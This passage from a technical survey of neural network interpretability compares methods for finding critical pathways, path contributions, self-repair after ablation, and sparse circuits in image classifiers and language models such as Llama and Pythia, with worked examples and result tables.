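The altered images in such a test look unlike anything the network saw in training, which could itself change the output. In the third test, remove-and-retrain, they therefore deleted the highest-scoring pixels, up to 90% of them, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the map is good, accuracy should collapse even after retraining. Training so many networks on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they used CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species.

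The table gives the area under the curve for both removal tests, where lower is better. GradCAM is an older method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients to produce a coarse heat map.

| Map | Least relevant first, CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap | ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
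| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway method does much better than scoring pixels directly in every test, and about as well as GradCAM. Without smoothing, GradCAM is slightly ahead on ImageNet and in the Birdsnap retraining test, where NeuronMCT is clearly behind. With smoothing, the pathway method matches or beats GradCAM. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that the smoothness of GradCAM's maps helps it in the retraining test. The pathway maps show finer detail than GradCAM's.

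They conclude from these results that the selected pathways correspond to critical features of the input, but the tests don't support so strong a claim. GradCAM does about as well without selecting any pathway, and the tests included no control with the same number of active units chosen at random, which would show whether the selection matters. The pathways in ResNet-50 also kept 30% of the units, so the tests provide little evidence about much sparser ones.

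*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason to test the claim about pathways directly. It proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem concerns input features, but NeuronIntGrad treats a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network, so the same concern applies. The researchers recommend defining the end task precisely, after which running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method.

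### Units that reveal the mechanism

A network may label both a single goldfish and a shoal as "goldfish" but process the two kinds of image differently. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) call each way of processing a mechanism. They count units as critical if their activations are enough to tell which mechanism the network used, regardless of how much the units contribute to the score. A unit that outputs exactly 1 on every goldfish image may add a lot to the score each time, but its activation can't be used to distinguish one goldfish image from another.

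Their objective works backwards from the output unit of the class:

$$S_l = \arg\max_{S}\ I\big(Z_l^{S};\, Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

Here $Z_l^S$ is the activations of the units $S$ in layer $l$ over many inputs, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one set of values reduces uncertainty about the other. A limit on complexity keeps $S$ small. The ideal solution is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of units that contains all the information the layer has about the selected units in the next layer.

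Finding the critical units exactly is intractable, so NeuCEPT looks in each layer for units that are informative about the final output. It gives every unit a "knockoff", an artificial variable that relates to the other units in the same way but has no link of its own to the output. It keeps the units that predict the output clearly better than their knockoffs do, then groups the inputs by those units' activations. Comparing units with knockoffs limits the expected share of wrongly selected units. Vu and colleagues set the guaranteed precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for a small digit classifier, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for a VGG network on CIFAR-10. At 0.4, more than half of the selected units could be wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover critical units that the method misses.

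To test NeuCEPT against a known answer, researchers trained a network to recognise all ten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as even or odd. A control network learned only the even/odd task. In the first network, NeuCEPT's groups matched the original digits best when it divided the even images into five groups, as the researchers had hoped. NeuCEPT also consistently distinguished the two networks, while the attribution methods, including integrated gradients, found almost no difference at some layers. However, the test assumes that the first network still uses information about the ten digits to decide between even and odd. The network still contains that information but may no longer use it for this task.

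In a medical example, NeuCEPT separated more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, whether or not the groups reflect different mechanisms. The model was CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and 60.6% of the positive predictions examined were correct. NeuCEPT found one group of 150 predictions in which 36.7% were correct and another of 180 in which 91.3% were. Heat maps for the less accurate group highlighted the edge of the image rather than the lungs.

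Vu and colleagues object that a high attribution score doesn't necessarily identify a mechanism. In their example, a unit in Inception-v3 separates images of single goldfish from images of shoals, but isn't among the most active units for the goldfish class. This is evidence against ranking units by average activation. It is weaker evidence against pathways defined for single images, since a unit that is active only for shoals could appear in the pathways for those images and be absent from the others. Their own method, NeuCEPT, needs many inputs from a class and doesn't define a pathway for a single image.

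### Baselines, correlated units and single scores

The zero baseline is easier to defend for units than for pixels, because a black pixel can be part of an object, while a ReLU unit outputs zero when it does not detect its feature. Khakzar and colleagues therefore treat zero as the absence of the feature. Ghorbani and Zou instead replaced a removed filter with its average output, to keep the statistics of the layer intact. Relative to that baseline, a unit whose output is zero can have a large negative score, as $h_2$ did in the three-unit network when the baseline was another input. *IG2* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a best baseline for integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, treats the baseline as one of several hidden choices. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations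 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Correlation is another reason to score units instead of pixels. Deleting one pixel of a dog would not change a perfect classifier's answer, whichever other pixels were present, so every pixel could score zero even though the dog as a whole determines the answer. Khakzar and colleagues argue that a unit already responds to a group of related pixels, but units are correlated too. If ten units share a function that a single unit performs elsewhere, each gets a tenth of the score, and all ten may fall below the cut-off. Scoring groups of units would fix this, but the number of possible groups again grows exponentially with the number of units. Vu and colleagues face the same difficulty because it is hard to choose between highly correlated units using knockoffs, so they merge similar units and select a representative.

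Ranking units one at a time also misses their combined effects. Ghorbani and Zou criticize scores computed within a single layer for leaving out interactions with units in other layers. One remedy is to score whole chains of units across several layers. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that conductance extends to such chains, and to groups of units within a layer. Scoring chains would prevent the disconnected pair in the second four-unit network, but there are far more chains than units to score.

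### Where the two definitions disagree

Pruning and contribution scores select similar pathways on many images. The pathways from NeuronIntGrad overlapped considerably with those from Distillation Guided Routing when its gates started at 1. However, pruning may select silent units, which contribution scores exclude. A successfully pruned pathway also reproduces the prediction by itself, whereas a pathway of top contributors may not. In the second four-unit network, for example, $a_1$ and $b_1$ alone give an output of zero.

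They also handle redundancy differently. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, generated images with two patches, each sufficient for the same output. A method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, the pixel version of pruning, tended to credit only one patch. Its credit for the two patches had a correlation of −0.68, compared with +0.21 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also gave substantial credit to patches built to have no effect on the output, so its more even split doesn't necessarily mean it assigns credit fairly.

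For two redundant units, each enough to saturate the output, pruning would keep one, NeuronIntGrad would credit both and NeuronMCT would credit neither.

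## Paths that cancel and units that compensate

A ranking of units by contribution doesn't show which of them passed signals to which, so it is not yet a route from input to output. The second four-unit network from the discussion of pruning was an example, since its two highest-scoring units were not connected. For an input $x$ above zero, it computes

$$a_1 = a_2 = x, \quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a_2), \quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 0.9a_2), \quad y = b_1 + b_2$$

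At $x = 1$, with a baseline of zero, scoring the three paths separately shows where the unit scores come from:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $x \to a_1 \to b_2 \to y$ | +1 |
| $x \to a_2 \to b_1 \to y$ | +0.9 |
| $x \to a_2 \to b_2 \to y$ | −0.9 |

The score of $a_2$ is zero because it is the sum of +0.9 and −0.9, and the score of $b_2$ is 0.1, the sum of +1 and −0.9. In a network this small, someone who knew the wiring could work out the path scores from the unit scores. A larger network has far more paths than units, so many sets of path scores fit the same unit scores.

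### The contribution of a single path

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define the contribution of a path $p$ as the product of the slopes along it, integrated as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value:

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_2}{\partial A_1}\,\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{dA_0}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

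Here $A_0$ is the input where the path starts, $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are the activations of the units on it, and $A_L$ is the output. As in integrated gradients, $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

At every point between the baseline and the input, the gradient is a sum with one term per path through the network. Integrating each term gives that path's contribution, and the contributions of all paths that start at an input feature add up to its integrated gradient. The contributions of the paths through a hidden unit add up to its conductance, and those of all paths add up to the change in output from the baseline. The same holds for a connection, a channel or any other part of the network, a property that Liu and colleagues call hierarchical completeness. It follows from the chain rule, so it is exact apart from numerical error in the integral.

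Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is mathematically equivalent to one in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020). Lu and colleagues studied how an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, chooses between "run" and "runs" after "the boys behind the tree". Their output was the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's, and their baseline replaced the subject with a point halfway between its singular and plural forms. The paths ran through the model's gates, which control what enters and leaves the memory.

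The same path carried the largest positive contribution in every type of sentence, but its share fell as sentences got longer. In the last column of the table, the first figure is for singular subjects and the second is for plural ones.

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share of positive total on the main path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47%, 33% |
| A phrase such as "behind the tree" | 6,946 | 10%, 5% |
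| A phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7%, 3% |

Lu and colleagues then tested the path by fixing gates at their average values. In sentences with a phrase, the full model chose the right verb 87% of the time. Fixing the gates on the main path lowered this to 51%, about the level of guessing, while fixing all the other gates lowered it to 70%. The path therefore matters far more than its share suggests. But they go too far in calling the overall contribution of the other paths insignificant, since accuracy fell by 17 percentage points without them.

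### A unit with two strong paths and a score of zero

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with the function $y = a + b - ab$. The network has two inputs and one intermediate unit, $c = ab$, so each input reaches the output both directly and through $c$. With a baseline of zero, their example uses $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, which gives $y = 3$.

On the way from the baseline, $a = -\alpha$ and $b = 2\alpha$. On the path from $a$ through $c$, the slope of $y$ with respect to $c$ is −1, the slope of $c$ with respect to $a$ is $b = 2\alpha$, and $a$ moves at a rate of −1. The contribution is therefore

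$$\int_0^1 (-1)(2\alpha)(-1)\,d\alpha = 1$$

The direct path from $a$ contributes −1, which cancels the +1 from its other path, so $a$ scores zero even though each path equals a third of the output in magnitude. The paths from $b$ contribute +1 through the product and +2 directly, so the four paths sum to 3.

Here $a$ affects the output even though its score is zero. Setting $a$ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 2, but if $b$ were zero, the same change would raise the output from −1 to 0. These two effects average to zero, so the Shapley value of $a$ is also zero.

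Path patching measures paths by intervention instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, used it to find out how much one attention head affects a later component directly:

1. Run the model on a different prompt and save the head's activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the saved activation in place of the head's own. Hold the other heads at their original values and recompute everything else.
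3. Record what the later component would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value in that component, and measure how much the output changes.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path through any of them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the technique into a general way of stating and testing which paths a behaviour depends on.

In the toy function, the baseline can serve as the "different prompt". Patching a path then means that it carries a signal of zero while the others stay as they are. The effect can depend on which other paths are patched at the same time:

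| Path | Contribution | Effect if no other path is patched | Effect if all others are patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ direct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ through the product | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| $b$ through the product | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| $b$ direct | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Patching either path through the product removes the product entirely, so it is counted twice in the third column and not at all in the last. Path contributions split it equally between the two paths, and in this function they equal the paths' Shapley values, though not in networks in general.

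Liu and colleagues patched the 100 strongest paths of one unit in a trained digit classifier while also patching random sets of other paths. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects, and the gap was smaller than much of the variation between the random sets.

### Searching for the strongest paths

A fully connected network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 units has about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths. If slopes came from a single point, finding the strongest path would be easy. Taking logarithms would turn the product of slopes into a sum, leaving the standard problem of finding the longest route through a graph. This method doesn't work with integration, because each path's contribution is then a sum of products, one for each step between the baseline and the input.

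Liu and colleagues use a best-first search. It begins at the output and works backwards, recording for each unit $i$ and each step $t$ the largest absolute product of slopes, $R_i(t)$, that any continuation from that unit can reach. It then builds paths from the input side. If $v_t$ is the product so far at step $t$, including the size of the step and the movement of the input, no path that continues from unit $i$ can have an absolute contribution above

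$$\sum_t |v_t|\,R_i(t)$$

The search always extends the partial path with the highest bound. It ranks completed paths by their exact value instead of a bound. Once a completed path ranks highest, no remaining path can be stronger, so the search reports it as the next strongest.

For the 12-layer network, the search found the 100,000 strongest paths in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast. The bound adds up absolute values, so it can be far too high for paths whose products change sign between steps, and the search wastes time on them. Memory is the more immediate limit. The 12-layer run needed 80 GB at its peak, over twice what the laptop had. For GPT-2 small, the slopes between just one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB.

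A list of important units is a poor substitute for this search. In a smaller network, Liu and colleagues also tried to build the strongest paths from the top units of each layer. They had to go through about 10,000 times as many paths as they were looking for, or about 100 times as many when they started from the top connections instead.

### How few paths account for the output

That smaller network has three hidden layers of 128 units and classifies handwritten digits. Less than 0.1% of its paths covered half of the output change, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer or nearly 10% of the units in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths.

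This is true of the shares but not of the absolute numbers. The network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is still 1.6 million, and these are no easier to interpret than the 13 or so units that make up 10% of a layer. The concentration is real, but part of the contrast is arithmetic, because choosing a tenth of the units in each of three layers leaves only a thousandth of the paths.

The most informative result comes from a single unit in the first hidden layer that was active on images of a 3 yet contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The unit score could not show whether its 16,384 downstream paths were all weak or were strong and cancelled. The path contributions showed that they cancelled, because the positive and negative totals were about as large as those for the digits 8 and 9, where the unit had a clear net effect. The same pattern appeared with black, grey, white and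 average images as the baseline.

Liu and colleagues had picked this unit because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution, so they also checked the other units in its layer, for every combination of digit and score. The ratio of gross to net contributions was about three times as high for paths as for connections in each of three networks with different random starting weights. Splitting a sum into finer parts can never reduce the total of the parts' absolute values, so some increase was bound to appear, but its size depends on the network.

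The third case is a convolutional network that models the mouse retina. It predicts how 36 ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain, fire during natural movies. The network has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so 256 paths lead to each cell if all positions in a channel count as one unit. For one cell at a moment of peak firing, three of these paths together nearly reproduced the receptive field (the pattern in the movie to which the cell's predicted firing was sensitive), with a correlation of 0.95 with the full field. Cancellation was common here too, and in the median cell the gross contributions were 6.2 times the net output.

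These are paths through the model, which only partly describes the animal. The model's predicted firing for this cell had a correlation of 0.57 with the recording, and the median correlation for all 36 cells was 0.42 on held-out data.

All three results come from networks with two or three hidden layers. Liu and colleagues also examined one large model, the image transformer ViT-B, but they looked only at pairs of attention heads, using 50 images from each of four classes. In ViT-B, paths through two heads made a small net contribution, typically with positive and negative parts of similar size. It is unknown whether a few unit-level paths dominate in a language model.

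### When other components make up for a removal

Cancelling paths also make removal tests misleading. In the four-unit network, zeroing $a_2$ leaves the output unchanged because $b_2$ compensates for the loss of $b_1$. $a_2$ would therefore appear irrelevant in a removal test, even though $a_2$ supplied most of the output through $b_1$.

Language models show the same effect on a larger scale, and researchers call it self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported an early case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the heads that normally copy a name to the output were missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for a baseball player's sport. They compared two measures of a layer's importance for the top-ranked next token. The direct effect is what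 the layer's own output adds to the token's score while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer's output comes from another prompt and later layers respond to the change.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the token's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches units off at random, so this compensation doesn't require dropout.

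A backup contributes little until another layer is removed, whereas a layer that responds to the removal by no longer lowering the score was already cancelling part of what the removed layer added, as one path through $b_2$ did. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this second response in GPT-2 small. After the removal of three name-copying heads, two heads that had been lowering the name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

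Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes. On average it was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the head was removed.

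Part of this compensation is a by-product of normalisation. Before computing token scores, the model divides its internal vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from a few feed-forward units that had been opposing the head. In one test on Llama 7B, a single unit out of 11,008 often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The units involved differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

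### Whether compensation needs a removal

Components can also offset one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to a model's internal vector. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

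When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up or down, the opposition from the next layer changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes supplied some of it instead, most strongly in the early layers. A standard removal test would have shown only this last result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the general point that a deletion is a single measurement, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The paper proposes varying the size of the change.

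Both kinds of response can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small language model. The experiment removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. With each removal, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens weakened, until the suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must react to something that reaches them indirectly.

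When researchers search for circuits by removing components, self-repair makes a small effect weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that a search would still find them even if it greatly underestimated their effects. They expect errors mainly in borderline cases and on narrow tasks where the repair is complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find backup components that a search of the intact model misses. It first removes the main circuit, then tests which remaining components have become important.

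## Sparse circuits behind language model predictions

A language model has far too many connections to test by removing them one at a time. Researchers looking for circuits (subgraphs that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task) therefore often start with attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect. It requires two prompts that differ in one respect and a number that measures the model's choice between two answers.

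### Scoring every connection at once

After "The book on the table", a model should prefer "is" to "are". Let $M$ be the model's score for "is" minus its score for "are". The search then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of $M$ with respect to every activation.
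3. Score each component $e$ by the difference between its two activations times the gradient.
4. Average the scores over many such pairs of prompts and keep the components with the largest absolute values.
5. Run the clean prompt again, hold everything outside the circuit at its corrupted value, and record $M$.

The score in step 3 is

$$s_e = \big(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

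A component that outputs 1.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, with a gradient of 2, scores (1.5 − 0.5) × 2 = 2. The score is gradient times activation, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, and it estimates how far $M$ would fall if the component took its corrupted value.

The edge version scores connections instead of components. Every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a shared internal vector, which later components take as input. Each later component's input is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier component, and each term counts as an edge. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

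Because slopes can change between the two prompts, a refined version averages them, as integrated gradients does. The averaged version can still rank edges wrongly. Suppose the output is $u^2 + 0.8v$, where $u = x^2$ and $v = x$, and $x$ moves from 0 to 1. Patching $u$ changes the output by 1, and patching $v$ changes it by 0.8. The averaged slope gives $u$ only 0.67, because it weights every step equally even though $u$ moves fastest near the end, where its slope is steepest. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which weights each slope by how far the activation moves at that step and gives $u$ its full 1. Across different samples of prompts, the circuits they found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with the averaged version.

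Step 5 gives the circuit its grade, called faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the full model scores 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. A circuit that favors neither verb would score 0 and still reach 50%, so values near 50% are less impressive than they look. Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, for example when the circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

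When the full model barely distinguishes the two answers on a prompt, the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is tiny. If the full model scores the answers 0.2 and 0, a circuit whose scores differ by 0.6 has a faithfulness of 300%, although it is off by only 0.4. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme values on single prompts arise this way, and they regard them as harmless.

### About 200 units for subject-verb agreement

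Until recently, researchers looking for small circuits tended to avoid individual units, because many thought the relevant information was spread over too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts in their four tasks ranged from simple subjects, such as "The parents", to subjects followed by a clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each task, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the feed-forward units and tested the top units on 40 others.

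About 200 units gave near-perfect faithfulness on average, with the same unit at two token positions counted as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward units at every position, so the circuit has less than 0.05% as many units as a single position. The search did not include the attention blocks, which kept running in full, so these units do not perform the task alone.

Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, completeness. They removed the circuit, kept everything else, and found that almost none of the behaviour remained. This is better evidence than faithfulness alone, which has the same weakness as the pruning objective.

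The usual alternative to units is a set of features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Melander and colleagues used to find groups of channels. In a language model, it rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad x \approx W_{\text{dec}} f + b'$$

Here $g$ is a function such as ReLU that sets most entries of $f$ to zero, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ and $b'$ are learned in training. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept even when no single unit does. The dictionaries in this comparison had eight features for every dimension of the vector. They reconstruct $x$ only approximately, so a circuit of features may also need an error term that nobody can interpret.

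Earlier work made units look worse than features partly because of where researchers measured them. A feed-forward block ends by mixing its hidden units into an output vector, and earlier comparisons used the entries of that vector as the "neurons". Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the model more likely to store information in individual units.

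The second choice was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, units still needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. Relevance patching (RelP) closed the gap. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats the attention weights, the scale of each normalisation and the on/off factor in each gate as constants. With these held constant, the model is linear except where each gated unit multiplies two numbers. If those numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but gradient times input gives them a total score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at the product, so that the scores sum to 6. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in this study.

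A circuit with few units can still need many edges. When Arora and colleagues searched for edges among the top 1,000 units, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Eighteen units and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, went further in a smaller model, Pythia-1B. They used prompts like "The key to the cabinet", where a second noun separates the subject from the verb. The final circuit has 18 feed-forward units and one attention head. Ten of the units, at the subject, respond more strongly to plural nouns. The head carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight units raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

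Unlike the faithfulness test, their test keeps the rest of the model running. On average, the model favoured the right verb by 3.48 in log probability, and it favoured the other verb by the same amount when the subject changed number. Replacing only the circuit's activations with those from the changed prompt moved the preference from 3.48 to −2.29, 83% of the way to −3.48. Replacing them with averages lowered the preference to 0.76, a loss of 78%. The same replacements across the whole region they searched, which has about 6,000 times as many units, gave 88% and 83%.

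Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They chose 21 candidate units using RelP scores and other analyses, then removed three that had little effect. They left out the first feed-forward layer because disabling it damaged the model's predictions in general. They also state that other components carry some of the agreement signal, so the circuit is the main channel but not the complete mechanism.

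To follow the circuit through training, they used a simpler count. They ranked the units at the subject position and recorded how many of the top-ranked units they needed to reach at least 50% on both tests. The second row of the table gives the median count across eight runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed.

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
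|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

These counts leave out units at the end of the prompt, which the 18-unit circuit includes, so they are not earlier sizes of that circuit. The sharp drop came after the models had learned the task. Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair 99.0% of the time at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. The number of units did not fall steadily or in every case. In two further runs of Pythia-410M, it rose again at the same time as sudden setbacks in training. Yao and colleagues offer no tested explanation for why the circuit shrinks.

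### How the attribution method changes the size

Switching from integrated gradients to RelP produced a smaller circuit for the same Llama model, so a circuit's published size depends partly on the method used to rank the units. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient estimate with a search that learns the ranking.

Each component gets a score $s_j$, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and turns the scores into soft gates that add up to it:

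$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j + c_k)}}, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = k$$

The constant $c_k$ is chosen so that the sum has the required value. A component with a gate of 0.7 outputs a mix of 70% of its current value and 30% of its corrupted value. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the clean answer. Because $k$ varies during training, the scores give a single ranking of components that can be used to select a circuit of any size. Each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

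The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such rankings, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the components and takes the area under the curve. A ranking whose circuits all matched the full model exactly would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerated the model's preference more than fivefold on average. They are very good at producing the right answer, but exaggerating the model's preference departs from its behaviour just as understating it would.

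Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshooting raises the area and that large circuits dominate it. They added a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit rates the right answer higher and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on whether the components were attention heads, units or features. It was ahead when training sampled small budgets more often. Two older methods that learn gates for one fixed size did well on the benchmark's own score but worse than gradient times activation on compactness, so which method finds the smallest circuit depends on the test used.

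### Graphs for a single prompt

An attribution graph explains one prediction, so it is closer to the critical pathways of image classifiers than a circuit derived from hundreds of prompts, which describes a task. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in their current form in 2025. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate what a block computes. The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the active transcoder features and the candidate next tokens, and each edge is weighted by how much one node contributes to another.

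Arora and colleagues built such graphs from ordinary neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. These results support the account of two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but they don't show what the other 234 neurons contribute.

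Choosing and naming groups of units by hand is slow, and researchers may see the patterns they hope to find. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *ADAG*. Their method describes each unit with two lists, one showing how much each word of the prompt contributed to the unit's activation and the other showing how much the unit contributed to each candidate answer. It groups units only if both lists are similar. Two units that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, so the method tends to put them in separate groups.

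One language model then writes a label for each group, and another tries to predict the group's contributions from the label alone. For eight groups in the capitals task, predictions from automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true effects on the answers, compared with 0.65 for human labels. For the contributions from the prompt, both kinds of label scored about 0.78. A high correlation means that the label summarises the attribution scores well, but the scores themselves could still be wrong.

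The method also treats attention weights as constants, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt through an attention head, but not why the head attended to Dallas.

### What a small circuit depends on

The corrupted prompt determines which behaviour the circuit explains. With "The books on the table" as the corrupted prompt, the two runs differ only in grammatical number. A component that responds identically in both runs scores zero, even if the model could not produce a verb without it, so the resulting circuit accounts only for the choice between "is" and "are". A corrupted prompt of random words would also bring in components that recognise the input as a sentence.

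The faithfulness percentage also depends on the replacement values. The neuron-basis study used average activations instead of corrupted ones. With averages over singular and plural subjects, the model might have no preference and score 0. If the circuit in the earlier example still scored 2, its faithfulness would then be 2/4, or 50%, instead of 75%. Percentages from studies that use different replacements are therefore not comparable.

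*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the choice of method can greatly change which components a circuit contains. For a Llama model completing a year with a later one, changing both the rule for combining scores across prompts and the replacement value produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086 (Jaccard similarity). On another task, the circuits found by two variants of attribution patching had an overlap of 0.071.

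Yao and colleagues found much more agreement at the top of the ranking. Scoring units against zero or against the changed prompt gave the same top 50 in the same order. When they also let gradients flow through later feed-forward layers, 42 of the top 50 units stayed in that group, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. All 18 units of the final circuit were among the first 35 under both versions and under integrated gradients. The strongest units can therefore be stable across methods, while the lower part of a long list mostly reflects the method. But this evidence comes from one grammatical task in one model, and they varied one choice at a time.

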